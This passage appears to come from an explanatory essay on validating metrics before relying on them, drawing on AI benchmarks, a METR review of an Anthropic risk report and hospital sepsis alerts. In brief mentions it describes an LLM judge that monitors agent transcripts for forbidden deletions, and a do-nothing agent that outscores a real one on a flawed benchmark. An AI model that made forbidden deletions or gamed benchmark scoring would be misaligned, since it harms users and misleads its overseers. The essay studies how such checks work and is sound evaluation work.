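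METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of the model supported this, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. The survey's conclusion was right, but that is a poor reason to use the same survey for the next model. A company deciding whether to release a model won't yet have evidence from months of public use.

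Outside review also has limits. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed the company to veto publication of the review, though Anthropic didn't veto it or remove anything. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can choose whether to request an outside review of a risk report, and it hadn't requested one for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

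### Eight things to write down before adoption

An institution can avoid many of these problems by writing down eight things before it sees any test results. Suppose the invented company wants to use the retry rate to decide which new models need an extra month of testing before release. It defines a faulty model as one that fails more than 40% of users' tasks.

| What to specify | Entry for the retry rate |
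|---|---|
| Stated use | Choosing which new models get an extra month of testing |
| Target outcome | Whether the model fails more than 40% of users' tasks in its first month after release |
| Frozen definition | Share of runs with more than five retries, counting retries by sub-agents; models above 20% get the extra month |
| New data | 500 random runs from each later model, none of them used to choose the thresholds |
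| Naive baseline | The cheaper of two fixed rules: extra testing for every model, or for none |
| Pass mark | Lower expected cost than the baseline, allowing for sampling error |
| Independent rerun | People outside the agent team recalculate the rate from the raw logs and label their own sample of runs |
| Expiry date | Six months, or sooner if the logging system or the agent's design changes |

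If the extra month leads engineers to repair a model, nobody will see what the target outcome would have been without the repairs. The company should therefore run the metric at first without acting on it, and record the decision it would have led to.

The baseline needs as much care as the metric. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that did nothing on τ-Bench Airline, the customer-service test. Some customers in the test ask for things the airline's rules forbid, such as changes to a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted an empty response as a correct refusal. The do-nothing agent scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Running the do-nothing agent first would have shown that 35% was not a good score.

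An independent rerun should use the institution's own cases, because a threshold that works in one place may not work in another. Emory Healthcare would have needed an alert threshold of 37 to catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second Epic model, while the University of Michigan would have needed 14. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases than expected.

Outsiders also need enough documentation to repeat the work. In Reuel and colleagues' database, the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. A buyer can make complete documentation a condition of the contract, which is easier than asking for it after the metric fails.

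### Setting the pass mark from the costs of mistakes

A metric can raise a false alarm about a sound model or miss a faulty one. Let π be the share of models that are faulty, s the metric's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. An extra month of testing costs A, and releasing a faulty model costs M. If the extra month always reveals the fault, then

expected cost per model = π × (1 − s) × M + [π × s + (1 − π) × f] × A

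The first part is the cost of missed faults and the second is the cost of the extra testing. Suppose that one model in ten is faulty, an extra month costs $1 million and releasing a faulty model costs $20 million:

| Rule | Share of correct decisions | Expected cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| No extra testing for any model | 90% | $2.00 million |
| Extra testing for every model | 10% | $1.00 million |
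| Metric that catches 80% of faulty models and flags 20% of sound ones | 80% | $0.66 million |
| Metric that catches 50% of faulty models and flags 2% of sound ones | 93% | $1.07 million |

The most accurate metric costs more than testing every model, so a pass mark based on accuracy would select the wrong metric. With these costs, a metric that flags 20% of sound models has to catch more than 62% of faulty ones to beat the baseline.

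The company also has to allow for chance in the test results. If the metric catches 16 of 20 faulty models, the company can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 60% in the long run, which isn't enough; it would have to catch 17. But if only one model in ten is faulty, the company would need about 200 models to find 20 faulty ones, and no developer releases that many. The retry rate's track record alone therefore can't justify using it in release decisions, however well it does on the next few models.

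A decision that costs less needs a lower pass mark and can use more cases. For example, only 8% of the flags from the judge that looked for forbidden deletions were real. If reading a transcript costs $5 and missing a deletion costs $500, reading is worthwhile whenever the chance of a deletion is above 1%. The judge easily passes that mark for choosing which transcripts to read, though its raw count of flags was useless for estimating the rate of deletions.

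The institution should count mistakes as staff will encounter them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second Epic model on 31,951 hospitalisations in two ways. Counting each hospitalisation once, using its highest relevant score, gave an area under the curve of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for every true one. The area under the curve fell to 0.62, and false alerts rose to 24 for every true one, when the model's predictions were evaluated hour by hour through each stay.

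If a hospital accepts ten needless checks to catch one case of sepsis early, the model passes on the first count but fails on the second, hourly count. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first count makes the model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, that count uses only the scores from the eight hours before onset, so it ignores earlier false alarms. The hourly count is closer to what clinicians experience, but it depends on how far ahead the model is meant to predict. Tuttle and colleagues used the general version of the model, and a version adjusted to the hospitals' own patients would probably have done better.

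### What changes once people rely on the number

A metric that passes all these tests can still stop working because people adopt it. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve it for its own sake.

This could happen to the retry rate without any dishonesty. In the original 1,000 runs, 300 had more than five retries, and 60 of those succeeded. Suppose engineers make the agent give up after its fifth retry. The retry rate falls from 30% to zero, so the agent meets the company's 20% limit. But those 60 runs now fail too, so the failure rate rises from 38% to 44%. The company would have predicted a fall to 20% based on the old relationship between retries and failures.

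Developers can weaken a benchmark without intending to. SWE-bench Verified took its tasks from public software projects that many companies use as training data, so models could learn the answers during ordinary training. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately. This reduces leakage but makes independent reruns harder, because outsiders can't see the tasks. One compromise is for an outside organisation to hold the private tasks and publish a sample after retiring them.

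Using a metric can also change the outcome that people check it against. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which can make the alert look correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model's introduction, so the effect was probably small. An AI company could have the same problem if its reviewers saw the judge's verdict before labelling a transcript. They would tend to agree with it, which would raise the judge's measured accuracy.

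Users and models change as well. People may give an agent harder work as they come to trust it, which raises its failure rate even if the agent is no worse. To detect these changes, the company can compare the metric's predictions with the target outcome in a random sample of 500 runs each month. If the metric predicts that 26% of runs will fail, chance alone would rarely move the observed rate by more than four points. A rate of 36% would be a clear reason to suspend the metric and investigate.

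An institution can't directly compare scores from a new version of a metric with earlier ones, just as it can't after changing judges, unless it runs both versions for a while. The hospitals in the 2026 study did this when they switched to Epic's second model. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one kept calculating scores in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at every site.

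### Using a metric before testing is finished

Careful validation takes time, and a benchmark may not stay useful long enough to justify it. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If testing a benchmark like that takes three months, an institution that waits for the result loses more than a third of the benchmark's useful life. Meanwhile, it still has to make decisions, perhaps with a worse metric or none. In OpenAI's view, even SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress before its faults began to dominate.

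Whether to use a metric before testing is finished depends on what it will be used for. Suppose a company thinks there is a 60% chance that a new metric is sound. If the company used it for release decisions, a sound metric would be worth $100,000 a month and an unsound one would cost $300,000. The expected result is 0.6 × 100,000 − 0.4 × 300,000, a loss of $60,000 a month, so the company should wait. If it used the metric only to choose which transcripts people read, a sound one might be worth $40,000 a month and an unsound one might cost $20,000. The expected result would then be a gain of $16,000 a month, so the company should start at once and continue testing.

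The bank guidance takes a similar approach. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start using a model earlier if it tells the people affected about the model's limitations and restricts or closely monitors its use. The same reasoning applies to published figures. Anthropic's automation index can inform public debate while outsiders test it, but a government shouldn't yet use it to trigger legal duties.

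Provisional use can become permanent, because a hospital that depends on an alert can't easily switch it off to see what happens without it. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both Epic models silently at the same time, but the hospitals needed the alerts to care for patients. At the hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, the second model was still running silently, so clinicians couldn't see its scores or react to them. An institution that can run a metric silently for a few weeks should do so before using it in any decision.

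An expiry date limits the risk only if the metric lapses automatically when no one has presented new test results by then. If people have to act to remove a metric, it may stay for years. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the study that found it weak.
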